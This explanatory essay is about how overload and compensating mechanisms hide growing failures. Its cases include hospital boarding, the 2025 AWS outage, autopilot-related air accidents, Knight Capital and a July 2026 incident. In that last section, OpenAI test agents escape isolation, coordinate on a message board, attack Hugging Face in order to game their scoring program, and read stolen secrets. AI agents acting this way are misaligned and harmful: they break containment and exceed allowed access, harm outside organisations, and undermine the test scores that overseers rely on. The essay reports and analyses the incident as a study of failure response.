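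The clerk's queue gives a rough idea of how much boarding can slow a department. Suppose an emergency department can treat ten patients an hour, seven arrive each hour, and the average patient spends 20 minutes there. If boarders take up a fifth of its capacity, the department can treat only eight an hour, and the average time triples to 60 minutes. Real departments treat many patients at once and for much longer than this, but they lose capacity in the same way. CAEP, the association of Canadian emergency physicians, says that boarding limits a department's ability to assess and treat new arrivals safely. It regards overcrowding as a result of wider failures in health policy and capacity, which emergency departments cannot correct by working more efficiently.

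Emergency departments have defenses too. One moved its admitted patients into the hallways of the wards that were supposed to take them, without asking the wards first. Others have diverted ambulances to neighboring hospitals, which some regions forbid. At best, such defenses shift the shortage elsewhere. They can also make the total shortage worse, as when a unit reserves a bed and leaves it empty.

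Other units reorganized themselves without taking anything from their neighbors. After budget cuts, psychiatric wards were delaying admissions, so one emergency department set up an area where a single nurse could monitor up to six psychiatric patients. This saved nursing time but did not relieve the shortage of psychiatric beds.

At another hospital, the emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to hold admitted patients, and the inpatient services agreed to provide the nurses. The emergency department lost space but got its own nurses back, and the wards gained somewhere to put patients during a bed shortage. This cooperation required both sides to see how their choices affected each other and to accept the effort of coordinating.

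Stephens and colleagues illustrate these strategies with examples and do not measure how much capacity each hospital gained or lost. They also allow that defense may sometimes be best for everyone, because an intensive-care unit that accepted every patient immediately might give all of them worse care. The one study they cite on moving patients to ward hallways found that those patients did no worse, so an aggressive move by one unit does not always harm the patients involved.

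*Minding the Gaps*, by Nemeth, Wears and colleagues, describes an evening when boarding had taken up almost all the space in an emergency department. At three that afternoon, the department was holding 43 admitted patients. Of these, 28 filled a separate area for boarders, and the other 15 were in the treatment areas and hallways. Admitted patients on ventilators occupied all four of the acute unit's critical-care bays.

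Then a critically ill patient arrived by ambulance during the shift change. Five more followed over the next four hours, along with others who were seriously ill. The staff ran out of stretchers and put new patients in chairs near the nursing station. The department became so crowded that it was hard to move around. Each new critical patient needed a space with particular equipment, so staff had to move whoever was already in it. They stopped treating anything that was not life-threatening. Staff later described the evening as a "free fall", in which they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them. They regained control at about 10 p.m., and Nemeth and colleagues know of no patient who came to harm.

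These clinicians extended their capacity even as they were running out of it, by improvising places for patients and giving up less urgent work. But losing track of the patients reduced their capacity further, because they could not put the sickest first without knowing who was sickest. Luck may also have contributed to the good outcome, and one evening without known harm is little evidence of how often a department can go through this safely.

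### Why help arrives too late

In principle, the hospital could have used a disaster plan, under which hospitals completely reorganize their work. But Nemeth and colleagues say that hospitals are reluctant to use these plans without an unmistakable outside event, such as a train crash. Six critically ill patients over four hours, on top of 43 boarders, gave the hospital no obvious moment to declare a disaster.

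Firefighters face the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. In a case from Woods and Branlat's work on how adaptive systems fail, every fire company (a crew with its own vehicle and equipment) at a fire was already committed when an explosion happened, so nobody was free to help. Such an operation can look under control until the explosion because every crew is busy with its task. But the commander has already reached saturation, since the only way to meet a new demand is to take a crew off another task.

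Woods and Branlat conclude that a commander who waits to ask for help until the need is certain will get it too late. More crews need time to reach the fire and get ready. If that takes ten minutes, the commander has to compare the crews on the scene with what the fire may require ten minutes from now, even though there may be no visible sign yet that more are needed.

A commander who calls for help early will sometimes not need it. Suppose that lacking a crew when one is needed does 50 times as much damage as calling one out unnecessarily. The commander should then call as soon as the chance of needing the crew passes 2 percent, and at that threshold 49 calls out of 50 would be unnecessary. If the city treats each of these as a mistake, its commanders will learn to wait. But crews standing by at one fire are not available for the next, so a commander who always calls for everyone reduces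 the capacity of the rest of the city. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how long help takes to arrive.

### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

In the clerk's office, a backlog eventually clears as long as new cases arrive more slowly than the clerk can handle them. Some overloads do not clear, because they create enough extra work to sustain themselves. Researchers who study large computer systems call this a metastable failure. At the same level of ordinary demand, the system can run normally or stay overloaded, and a brief shock can push it from normal operation into lasting overload.

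Retries are a common cause of overload. Suppose an online shop's database can answer 100 requests a second, and customers make 80. If the shop's software gets no answer within one second, it resends the request, up to two times. Normally every answer arrives in time, so there are no retries. But if a fault stops the database for a minute, every request goes out three times, and as many as 240 a second pile up.

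When engineers repair the fault, the database can again answer 100 requests a second. But it starts with requests that have been waiting much longer than a second and have already timed out. Although the database is working at full speed, almost all its answers are useless, so the retries continue. To end the outage, engineers also have to break this loop, for example by emptying the queue or turning most customers away for a while.

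If customers had been making only 30 requests a second, the shop would have recovered without help. Even with every request sent three times, the database would have received at most 90 a second and could have cleared the backlog. In this example, the shop becomes vulnerable at about 33 requests a second, a third of what the database can handle. Above that level, a short fault can cause a long outage, even if the shop has had excellent response times for years.

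Hospitals that go solid have a similar loop. When beds are scarce, staff have more reason to hide free ones, which makes beds scarcer. So the hospital might still be solid the next day even if the relative who was late for patient D arrived.

#### The AWS outage of October 20, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had a large outage that began just before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted more than 14 hours. The outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, along with some of Amazon's own streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS gives its account of what went wrong in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025).

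The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Computers find DynamoDB's network address by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS). One AWS program regularly writes new plans for DynamoDB's DNS entries. Three copies of a second program apply these plans independently, so that the failure of one would not stop the others.

That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the cleanup deleted that old plan while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's main entry for the region with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and had restored all the entries by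 2:25 a.m.

The outage also affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 manager program keeps a "lease" on each physical machine. To maintain the lease, the manager and the machine must check in with each other every few minutes, and these checks relied on DynamoDB. Leases gradually expired during the two and a half hours that DynamoDB was unavailable. Virtual servers that were already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

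Once DynamoDB was back, the manager began renewing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before the manager could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". As with the retries in the online shop, the loop kept the manager too busy to make progress even after the original fault was gone, though AWS does not use the term metastable failure.

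AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so engineers had to work one out while taking care not to make things worse. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting selected computers that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish in time. By 5:28, three hours after the DNS fault ended, every machine had a lease again. The fault itself had lasted less than three hours.

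The recovery then overloaded the program that distributes network settings, which every new virtual server needs before it can communicate. The program had a large backlog from the night. From 6:21 customers could start new servers, but the servers could not reach the network for some time. This overload was closer to the clerk's ordinary backlog. Engineers reduced the load, and delays were back to normal by 10:36.

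Those delays caused another problem in AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers. A checking system regularly tests the servers and removes any that seem unhealthy. It began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers failed the test, left service, passed the next test and came back. This switching overloaded the checking system. Its checks fell behind, and an automatic safeguard responded by taking still more capacity out of service, leaving some customers with too little for their traffic. Like the intensive-care unit that delayed admissions, the safeguard was working as its designers intended but making the shortage worse. At 9:36 engineers turned it off, which brought all the healthy capacity back.

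Customers also could not open or update support cases until 2:40 in the morning. AWS had designed its support center to switch to another region in an outage, and it did. The designers had prepared a way to bypass the system that supplies account information if it failed to respond. But the system returned wrong information instead, which locked legitimate customers out.

This account comes from AWS, the company that had the outage. It gives no figures for how many leases the manager could renew in an hour or how many had expired, so we cannot tell how close the manager was to its limit beforehand. But the sequence of events is detailed enough to show that the recovery work overloaded the manager. AWS has since said it will add tests of how the manager recovers and make the system that distributes network settings limit incoming work based on the length of its queue.

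## Decompensation: how compensation hides a growing problem

Decompensation has two phases. In the first, a unit works harder to counter a growing problem, and the results that people watch stay normal. Outsiders can see much less of this than of overload, which usually leaves signs such as a long line or patients in hallways. The second phase begins when the unit's response reaches its limit and the results collapse. The collapse seems sudden to anyone who watched only the results, although the unit had been approaching saturation the whole time.

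The term "decompensation" comes from cardiology. When disease weakens the heart, the body compensates. The heart beats faster, blood vessels narrow to keep blood pressure up, and the kidneys retain salt and water, which increases blood volume. The person may feel fairly well for months or years. But if the heart keeps weakening, these responses eventually can no longer compensate. Fluid collects in the lungs, and a patient who seemed stable a week earlier may struggle to breathe. Doctors call this acute decompensated heart failure.

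In heart failure, compensation also makes the underlying problem worse. Narrower vessels force the heart to push harder with each beat, and the extra fluid stretches it. Some compensation doesn't have this effect. For example, running a heater longer on a cold night doesn't make the night colder. Emergency staff who skip breaks are more like the heart, because they are tired the next day and can do less.

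Bleeding shows the same pattern within minutes or hours. A healthy adult can lose a fifth of their blood and still have nearly normal blood pressure, because the heart speeds up and the vessels tighten. A nurse who checks only the blood pressure would think the patient is stable, but a rise in pulse from 80 to 115 shows that the body is working hard to keep the pressure normal.

### Why the warning is in the effort

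A simple machine shows how much time a supervisor can gain by watching effort. Sand falls at 2 kilograms a minute onto one end of a platform on springs, and an automatic jack pushes up under that end with just enough force to keep the platform level. The jack can support at most 20 kilograms, and any weight beyond that tilts the platform. A supervisor who notices a problem needs five minutes to reach the sand and stop it.

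| Minute | Sand on the platform | Weight the jack supports | Unsupported weight, which causes tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 kg | 0 kg | 0 kg |
| 5 | 10 kg | 10 kg (50%) | 0 kg |
| 10 | 20 kg | 20 kg (100%) | 0 kg |
| 12 | 24 kg | 20 kg (100%) | 4 kg |
| 15 | 30 kg | 20 kg (100%) | 10 kg |

If the supervisor watches the tilt, they see nothing wrong until minute 10 and stop the sand at minute 15, when 10 kilograms are unsupported. If an alarm instead sounds when the jack reaches 50 percent of its strength, the supervisor hears it at minute 5 and stops the sand at minute 10, just in time to prevent any tilt.

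An alarm at 50 percent is early enough only for these particular numbers. Suppose the load grows by *r* kilograms a minute, the jack can support *C* kilograms, and the supervisor needs *d* minutes. The jack reaches its limit after *C*/*r* minutes. An alarm set at a fraction *f* of the jack's strength sounds after *fC*/*r* minutes, and the supervisor acts *d* minutes later. To be in time, the supervisor needs *fC*/*r* + *d* to be no more than *C*/*r*, which means

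*f* ≤ 1 − *rd*/*C*.

At 2 kilograms a minute, the right-hand side is 0.5. At 3 kilograms a minute, it falls to 0.25, and if the alarm were still set at 50 percent, the supervisor would arrive too late, with 5 kilograms unsupported. Above 4 kilograms a minute, the jack reaches its limit in less than five minutes, so no alarm on the jack can give enough warning.

The supervisor therefore needs to know how fast the load on the jack is rising as well as how high it is. A jack that has supported a steady 14 kilograms all week is probably in no danger, but one whose load has risen from 2 kilograms to 8 in the last three minutes has only about six minutes left. The supervisor needs five of those minutes to respond.

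Real controllers rarely keep the error at exactly zero. Many respond to the error itself, so a steadily growing load would leave the platform with a slight, constant tilt. That tilt doesn't give much warning either, because it doesn't start to grow until the jack reaches its limit.

If the jack keeps pushing at that point, the unsupported weight grows from zero by 2 kilograms a minute. If it switches itself off instead, all 20 kilograms come down on the end of the platform at once, and whoever has to take over faces the entire problem that the jack had been hiding.

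### China Airlines Flight 006

Autopilots have hidden growing problems from pilots in a similar way. On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, northwest of San Francisco. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight, largely from recorder data, in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

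At about 10:11 the automatic throttle system commanded more power to maintain speed. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing did not. With more thrust on the left, the airplane tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots can counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use the rudder to control roll. It could only move panels on the wings by turning the control wheel to the left, up to a limit of 22.9 degrees.

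| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the airplane |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In a little over a minute, the autopilot went from using less than a third of its range to using all of it, while the bank angle hardly changed. The wheel passed the halfway point at least half a minute before it reached the limit. Pressing a rudder pedal takes a second or two, so a warning at the halfway point could have been early enough if the captain had understood it. The recorder shows that he used no rudder before he lost control.

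The captain was concentrating on the airspeed, which kept falling. He switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. This also removed the autopilot's leftward correction, and the airplane rolled onto its back. From 10:14:50 it fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots were in cloud by then, and they thought their attitude instruments, which show whether an airplane is level, had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the airplane came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. The descent had torn large pieces off the tail. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

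The autopilot left some signs of the problem visible. The airspeed was falling, and the wheel in front of the captain had turned well to the left. After 10:13:43, for about a minute before the dive, the instruments also showed the airplane rolling right. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments properly, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

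That finding is compatible with decompensation. The captain recalled that he did not "feel" anything unusual when the engine failed to respond. If he had been flying by hand, he would have had to hold the wheel further and further to the left, and he might have recognized what was wrong from the growing effort. With the autopilot on, he had to look to notice the problem, at a moment when he was busy with something else.

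### Comair Flight 3272

In the Comair accident, the autopilot disconnected automatically. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), the twin-propeller Embraer was approaching Detroit on January 9, 1997, with 29 people on board. A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on its wings. The FAA's accident summary, *Embraer EMB-120RT*, describes how the ice, low airspeed and retracted flaps together affected lift and drag.

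An air traffic controller told the pilots to slow to 150 knots and then, at 15:53:59, to turn left. The airplane began the turn about six seconds later. By 15:54:10 it had banked 23 degrees to the left, and the control wheel began to move back to the right. This would normally stop a bank from growing, but the bank kept getting steeper over the next 14 seconds, even as the wheel moved further right.

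At 15:54:20.8 the captain commented on the low-speed indicator, and about three seconds later he said "power". The autopilot disconnected half a second later, with the bank already growing beyond 45 degrees. In less than two seconds the wheel swung from about 18 degrees right to about 19 degrees left, and the airplane rolled from 45 degrees to about 140, most of the way onto its back. The cockpit recording ended 16 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody survived the crash.

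The autopilot warning sounded as the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had no time to prepare to take over. At about the same moment, a device began shaking the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to take control of an airplane that was steeply banked, close to a stall and suddenly without the correction that had been opposing the roll.

The masking was also less complete than in the platform example. The bank was visible and growing for the last 14 seconds, but the pilots had agreed to a left turn, so a left bank would not have looked wrong at first. The clearer sign was that the wheel was moving right while the airplane continued to roll left. To notice this, a pilot had to compare the autopilot's actions with their effect.

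The NTSB attributed the accident mostly to factors other than the autopilot. It found that the FAA had not set adequate standards for certifying aircraft to fly in icing conditions, required adequate minimum airspeeds for those conditions, or ensured that US airlines adopted an approved procedure for using the airplane's deicing system. The board also criticized the crew's decision to fly so slowly with the flaps retracted, and Comair's unclear guidance on speeds. The autopilot contributed by opposing the roll for some seconds and then leaving the crew almost no time to recover.

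Both accidents support showing pilots how hard the automation is working. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* recommends a cockpit interface that does this by showing what the automation is trying to do, what limits its ability to do it, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, and how the crew can intervene. In the 747, such a display might have shown the captain that the autopilot had almost no leftward control remaining.

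Autopilots correct for gusts and small imbalances on ordinary flights, which leaves pilots more attention for everything else. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, acknowledged that new cockpit automation had brought economic and safety benefits. Two accidents don't justify making autopilots compensate less. Nor can they show how often compensation ends in an accident, because most flights on which it works leave no accident report.

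### When automation compensates for other automation

On the China Airlines flight, the automatic throttles increased thrust on the three working engines, and the autopilot offset the resulting imbalance. Each system was functioning properly, and together they kept the airplane nearly level while the autopilot used up its range of correction.

Woods summarizes a wider study of such interactions by Rayo and colleagues, *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025). They re-analyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents using "automation centered process tracing", which means they reconstructed each event step by step, following the automation, to find out how each development led to the next. They looked at how mismatches arose between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how these were resolved.

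They found that one automated system can hide the misbehavior or wrong settings of another. They also found that compensating for another system's misbehavior can bring the aircraft into unusual states that are even harder for the crew to recover from. So compensation may make a problem worse as well as delay the moment when people notice it.

Safeguards can mislead people too. Some automated systems are meant to catch failures in other systems, and when they raise no alarm, a crew may reasonably assume that all is well. Rayo and colleagues found that when such a safeguard misses a failure, it can delay or misdirect the crew's diagnosis. They also found that automation whose settings are hard to change can lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". The Comair handover fits that description, though it may not have been one of their eighteen cases.

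Like the two accidents above, these cases show what can happen but not how often it happens. The study's title also refers to ways in which automation helped, so the study is not an argument against automation in general. One of its themes is that flight crews are central to resolving automation problems, which they do by changing which systems are active and how they are set.

A second layer of compensation can hide a problem for longer or reveal it sooner. Suppose the platform has a backup jack that supports up to 10 kilograms beyond what the main jack can hold. The platform now stays level until minute 15. A supervisor who watches only the tilt still acts five minutes after it begins, at minute 20, and again finds 10 kilograms unsupported, so the backup has only postponed the problem. But if an alarm sounds when the backup starts working at minute 10, the supervisor can stop the sand at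 minute 15 and prevent any tilt. A backup is therefore much more useful if people know when it has started working.

### Silent corrections in AI systems

Companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, could create the same layers. One agent may correct another's mistakes, or employees may correct them before customers see the result. Woods warns that software agents will misbehave as people give them more authority, and that the consequences will grow with their capabilities. His supporting cases come from aviation and from failures of large computing services, including the AWS outage of October 2025.

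The automation in the AWS outage followed fixed procedures and had not been absorbing a growing fault, so the outage is not an example of decompensation in an AI system. Woods does describe people compensating in computing, where engineers who run large online services successfully handle a stream of incidents that threaten to become outages. People could plausibly compensate for AI agents in the same way. The two examples below are hypothetical and only show how the pattern could arise.

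Suppose a company has an AI agent process 1,000 invoices a day, and at first it gets 20 of them wrong. Two clerks check every invoice and have time to correct up to 60 a day. Suppliers keep changing their invoice formats, and each week the agent makes 5 more mistakes a day. After eight weeks, the clerks have reached their limit of 60 corrections a day, but every invoice that leaves the office is still right. A week later, 5 wrong invoices get through each day, and three weeks after that, 20 do.

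A manager who looks only at the finished invoices would see eight perfect weeks, and wouldn't know that the clerks' corrections had tripled unless somebody had counted them. The manager might decide that the agent no longer needs checking. If the manager then moved the clerks to other work, wrong invoices would jump from zero to 60 a day. This would be like the jack switching itself off, except that the manager would have removed the clerks because their corrections were working so well.

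An agent can also compensate for its own unreliability by trying again. Suppose a program checks each result and gives the agent up to five attempts at a task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the agent completes the task with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^5.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average number of attempts per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 99.999% |
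| 60% | 1.6 | 99% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 83% |
| 10% | 4.1 | 41% |

When each attempt's chance of success falls from 90 percent to 60 percent, customers would notice little, since the agent still completes 99 percent of its tasks. But the average number of attempts per task rises by almost half. If the chance then falls to 30 percent, the agent fails at one task in six. A company that tracked attempts as well as completed tasks would have a warning before most of its customers noticed a problem.

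### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they will not be. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may misunderstand it the same way all five times. The task would then fail, and retrying would not hide the problem.

It also assumes that the program recognizes wrong results. If the program accepts them, the output may look normal, but nothing is compensating for the errors, so customers already have bad results and may not know it. An autopilot that is compensating, by contrast, does keep the wings level, at least for a while.

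Because of this, a count of corrections can mislead. Suppose the invoice agent still makes 60 mistakes a day, but the clerks get tired and catch only 40. The company's records would show corrections falling by a third, which looks like an improvement, while 20 wrong invoices go out each day. To find out whether the agent is making fewer mistakes or the clerks are missing more, the company could plant a few known errors among the invoices and see how many the clerks find.

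People's ability to correct an AI system can also vary with the difficulty of the problems. Woods reports a study in which AI assistance had both helpful and harmful effects as difficulty varied. Explanations from the AI did not improve how well people and the AI performed together. If people correct the AI well on easy cases and badly on hard ones, they could reach their limit because the cases have become harder, even if the AI makes no more mistakes than before.

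A single AI model may have no effort to measure. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether the answer is right or wrong. Some models write longer reasoning on difficult problems, but a model can also give a wrong answer quickly. Nothing in a model clearly corresponds to a control wheel that has turned 20 of its possible 22.9 degrees. Companies are more likely to find useful measures of effort in the surrounding system, such as retries, corrections and the hours people spend checking.

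The limit may also be less fixed than in an aircraft. A company with enough computers can start a hundred more copies of a checking agent within minutes, while a hospital cannot find a hundred more nurses that quickly. This could postpone saturation for a long time. But identical copies are likely to miss the same errors, so adding copies helps when there are more mistakes of a kind the checker can recognize, but does little about a new kind it can't recognize.

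More checking could do harm if the checker misunderstands the situation. Woods cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Suppose a supplier starts charging in euros and a checking agent still assumes dollars. The agent might "correct" every accurate invoice from that supplier, introducing more errors as its corrections increased.

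Some AI failures may have no compensating phase. An agent that deletes the wrong database on its first day of use was not compensating for a growing disturbance, so a record of its effort would not have warned anyone.

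## When failures unfold faster than people can notice and respond

If a failure gives no early warning, people can respond only after it has begun. They have to notice it, diagnose it, decide what to do and then do it. The total time this takes is the response time, and it has to be shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose a faulty program starts corrupting a company's files, and an automatic backup will overwrite the last good copies in 50 minutes. The staff need 20 minutes to notice, 25 to find the cause, 10 to agree to shut the program down and 5 to do it. That takes 60 minutes, so they lose the files permanently. If any technician could stop the program without knowing the cause, the staff would skip the diagnosis and perhaps half of the discussion. They would finish in 30 minutes and could look for the cause afterward.

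### What a delay costs

Delay matters even without a deadline, because damage keeps growing. How much it matters depends on the kind of growth. The table compares a program that corrupts 10 files every minute with programs that start with 10 corrupted files and double the number at regular intervals.

| Response time | 10 files a minute | Doubling every 10 minutes | Doubling every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
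| 10 minutes | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 80 | 640 |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 640 | 40,960 |

If harm grows by the same amount each minute, responding in half the time halves the added harm. If it doubles every 10 minutes, it grows to 64 times its original size in 60 minutes but only 8 times in 30. In general, harm that doubles every *D* minutes grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* minutes, so people have to respond within *D* × log₂*F* minutes to keep it to *F* times its original size. If a system runs twice as fast, harm doubles in half the time and people have half as long to respond, so a team that was just fast enough before can be far too slow.

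Damage that doubles also looks harmless for a long time. After 20 minutes, the slower of the two doubling programs has corrupted only 40 files, so a technician might reasonably finish another job first. The doubling eventually stops, but only because the program runs out of files to corrupt.

Saving a minute helps equally at any stage, but in the example a better shutdown button could save at most 5 of the 60 minutes, while a better alarm could save up to 20. People take longer to notice a disturbance when something else masks it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines flight. The failure can also shorten the time available. Woods cites an aviation study by Rayo and colleagues, which found that misbehaving automation can speed up events, including in busy phases of flight, when crews have less time for diagnosis than they expect.

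### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, software at the US brokerage firm Knight Capital traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest the program. On August 1, certain customer orders activated the old program, and it sent orders without stopping.

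Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it now had to buy. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 e-mails that named the order software and described an error. The market opened at 9:30, so the employees had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do this damage. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alarms, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

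Soon after trading began, senior staff noticed an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Finding the cause was harder, because that account collected positions from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. The screen also didn't show each account's limit, so whoever was watching had to know it already.

The technology team looked for the cause while the servers were still sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is a common first step when software fails. Here it caused the old program to run on those servers too, and they began making the same error as the eighth.

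Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second.

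An automatic stop at that limit would therefore have prevented nearly all of the loss. It is less clear whether a stop would have been practical, since the SEC gives no figures for how often the account came near $2 million on ordinary days. But one of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies from trading when their gains or losses went past a limit.

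In a smaller accident the previous October, a Knight trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August accident.

### Trading pauses in 2010 and 2015

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic stops for years, with mixed results. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. In a joint report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large US companies.

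At 2:32 that afternoon, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program adjusted its speed to the market's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds, under a rule meant to prevent sudden large price moves. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. According to the joint report, selling pressure had eased during the pause and more buyers had come forward.

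The price may have been about to recover anyway, but the pause could plausibly have caused the recovery because it interrupted a loop in which trading led to more trading. The stop didn't require anyone to diagnose the crash, which nobody could have done in five seconds. However, it covered only the E-mini market. Many individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover, and a few traded for as little as a penny.

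Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks. If a stock's price stays at the edge of a set range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. On August 24, 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in China, and trading paused 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, according to SEC staff.

Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of stocks and trade like a single stock. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the stocks inside it by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning some of those stocks were not trading, so the traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and many withdrew. Some funds' prices dropped far below the value of their holdings, which set off more pauses.

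Each pause followed a sensible rule for one security, but together the pauses made it harder to price everything connected to those securities. Woods would call this working at cross-purposes. The day showed that hundreds of separate stops can behave very differently from a single stop in a central market. We can't conclude that the market would have been better off with no pauses, because some prices might have fallen further without them. Exchanges later changed their rules for restarting trading after a pause.

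### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test, and they attacked mainly to learn how that program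 worked.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the time of the last action, which comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Responders trace it to a test run, and on-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
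| July 5 | A second alert follows after agents overload a shared service. Responders take the service offline and revoke the agents' access. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal information from Hugging Face's systems for the first time. |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents take their last action at Hugging Face, after its security team has cut off their network access. |
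| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts containing them. |

The agents had internet access for about eleven and a half days before the alert of July 19. OpenAI took another five and a half hours, only 2 percent of the total time, to start stopping the runs. Even an instant response to that alert would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended almost six days earlier.

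The five and a half hours did matter to OpenAI itself, because at 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. Stopping the runs within two hours of the alert would have prevented this.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also moved quickly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they went from a foothold on one machine to full control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. July 11 was a Saturday. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them while it was happening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any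 day of the week.

The agents found one another quickly at first, but that early pace was a poor guide to what followed. METR reports that more than 50 were using the main message board within a few hours of the first message. If "a few" means three, their number doubled about every 32 minutes, and at that rate all 1,200 would have joined in less than six hours. They joined over several days instead, partly because OpenAI launched more groups of agents on July 10 and 11.

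METR's findings have limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not investigate how OpenAI detected and handled the attack, so that part of the timeline is the company's own account.

### Fast events and unseen events

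A failure was too fast for people if someone who understood the first available sign and had the authority to act on it would still have been too late. If that person could have acted in time, the problem was in noticing, interpreting or deciding.

The flash crash was fast by this standard, and so was Knight's accident once the market opened, when each minute of diagnosis cost about $10 million. But the e-mails had begun arriving an hour and a half earlier, and a single employee who read and understood them could have kept the faulty server out of the market.

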